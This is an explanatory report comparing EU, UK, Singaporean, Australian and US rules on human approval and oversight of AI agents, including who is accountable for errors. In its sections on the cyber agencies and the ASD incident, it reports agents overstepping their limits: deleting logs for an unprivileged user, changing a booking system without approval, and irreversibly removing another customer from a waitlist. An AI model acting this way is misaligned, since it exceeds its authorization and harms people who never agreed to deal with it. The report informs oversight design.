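A separate data protection rule for decisions about people is already in force. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Rejecting a job applicant would normally have such an effect, but renaming a customer's file would not.

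There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article but keeping these three grounds.

If an agent rejects job applicants as their forms arrive, and a recruiter reviews the rejections on Friday and can reinstate anyone, the decisions are almost certainly still "solely automated" under Article 22 of the GDPR. When a company relies on a contract or consent to make such decisions, Article 22 lets the person demand human intervention and contest the decision. If the chance of a later correction were enough to make a decision human, the right to demand human intervention would itself exempt decisions from Article 22.

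Approving each rejection before it goes out would count as human involvement only if the recruiter considers each case. European data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A recruiter who approves two hundred rejections in an afternoon would probably not meet that standard.

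EU law may treat a process as automated even if a person formally makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

The UK loosened this rule in its own version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026, generally allow significant decisions to be made without a person, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

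The recruiter's case is also clearer under the UK text. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and someone who first looks on Friday took no part in Monday's decision. Being solely automated matters less in the UK than in the EU, because the company can usually still make such decisions if it provides the safeguards. But checking a sample every Friday doesn't replace those safeguards, since a rejected applicant who asks for human intervention has to get it.

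### Singapore's checkpoints

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale, and recommends that companies choose "significant checkpoints" where a person must approve. It suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision;
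- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA offers these items as examples, so a company can still let an agent email colleagues a meeting time without approval, even though the second item, read strictly, would hold every email and every $4 payment for approval. IMDA also prefers controls built into the system to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget", and recommends denying an action when the approver can't be reached.

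One of the framework's case studies shows how hard it can be to decide when intervening afterwards is enough. Dayos, a business software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
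| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

Dayos considers everything in the first group reversible. That is doubtful for access requests, because two weeks is a long time to have access to the wrong files. The person who confirms the action may also be the one who requested the access. "Access request" and "permission change" could describe the same event, in which case whether an engineer sees it might depend on the ticket's wording.

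### What the cyber agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate [ASD], 2026) gives the most specific guidance on logs and permissions. Six cyber agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published it on May 1. The guidance is voluntary and much more cautious than Singapore's framework, recommending that organizations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

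The agencies give an example in which someone tells an agent to install a security patch "and while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because it has permission to change files almost anywhere, even though the person asking isn't a member of the privileged IT group. Several of the agencies' recommendations would help to prevent this:

- Give each agent only the access its task requires, and never let it change its own privileges.
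- Keep agents where they can't write to logs.
- Hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.
- Require approval before high-impact actions, including system resets and the deletion of critical records.

The agencies also want system designers or operators, not "the agentic AI system", to decide when an action needs approval. It is unclear whether Claude Code's auto mode meets this recommendation. People write its rules, but the classifier that applies them is arguably part of the same system as the agent. To be safe, a company could write fixed approval rules for its most dangerous actions and leave the rest to the classifier.

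Australia has since strengthened its advice. Its Information Security Manual used to recommend that AI applications flag risky actions for approval, with each organization defining what was risky. ASD's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) replaced this with a recommendation to require human approval before "sensitive or high-impact actions". The manual isn't itself law, but other rules can require an organization to follow it.

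Neither wording would necessarily have covered an incident that ASD (2026) described in August. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. Without approval, the assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. This harmed someone who had never agreed to deal with the agent, but few companies would class a change to a gym waiting list as high-impact. To catch it, a gate would need a rule about actions that affect other people, like the rule in Claude Code's classifier about changing jobs the agent didn't create.

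### American standards are still in progress

NIST is developing guidance on AI agents, but much of the detail is still to come. In January it asked for comments on topics including human supervision, escalation and logging, according to Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards*. It also plans two guides to applying its security catalog to agents, one for single agents and one for groups. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, had no draft of either when NIST last updated it on October 20.

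That title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The term here doesn't mean a system smarter than people.

The most relevant finished document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, from NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026). It is voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them. It concentrates on noticing and stopping an agent that takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take, such as unauthorized payments. None of its ten main practices is about approving actions in advance. It recommends that organizations build ways to stop agents quickly, practice using those methods in drills, and learn from near misses, where an agent almost caused an incident.

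### Do the rules test whether oversight works?

The texts differ in what they would hold for a person and in how they would find out whether that person is paying attention.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What needs a person first | How it addresses the quality of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but doesn't apply yet | Acting on a remote biometric match | Oversight must be effective, with no minimum catch rate |
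| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now | Significant decisions about people, with three exceptions | Guidelines require meaningful involvement |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Binding now | Some significant decisions that use sensitive data | Involvement must be meaningful |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Regular audits of the people who approve |
| Six cyber agencies' guidance | Voluntary | High-impact actions and log deletion | Tests of whether agents can get around approval |
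| US incident practices | Voluntary | No general list | Drills, and checks on the monitors |

A 2025 position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describes a range of tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments. The choice of test matters. The permission prompts in Anthropic's experiment would pass a checklist because they let the tester refuse, yet most testers approved the dangerous command.

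Singapore's IMDA comes closest to measuring how well people supervise agents. It suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide, because few rejections and quick answers may mean that nobody is reading. These are useful warning signs but weak proof, because a careful person supervising an agent that rarely makes mistakes would also approve nearly everything. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting a known error, which tests more directly whether the supervisor would catch a real one.

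### Who answers for a missed error?

Binding law mostly holds organizations responsible. Under the GDPR and its UK version, responsibility falls on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use the personal data. Under the AI Act, the provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the company using it must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The maximum fine for violating Article 14 of the AI Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to agentliability-eu.

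Article 14 requires effective oversight, not perfect results, so one missed error doesn't by itself prove a breach. A company that trained its overseers and gave them enough time to do the job would be in a much better position than one that had a single employee handle hundreds of approvals an hour.

The voluntary texts leave more for companies to decide. The six cyber agencies recommend clearly assigning responsibility for errors but don't say who should have it. They warn that when several agents contribute to a payment, fragmented logs can make it hard to tell which one caused an error. IMDA says that both the organizations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them are accountable, and recommends that contracts set out what outside suppliers must do.

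The PocketOS deletion involved Cursor's agent, Anthropic's model, Railway's hosting and a token that PocketOS itself had created. Under Singapore's approach, PocketOS would remain accountable for using the agent, regardless of what it could recover from the other three companies under its contracts. Its customers, the car rental businesses, would therefore know to go to PocketOS.
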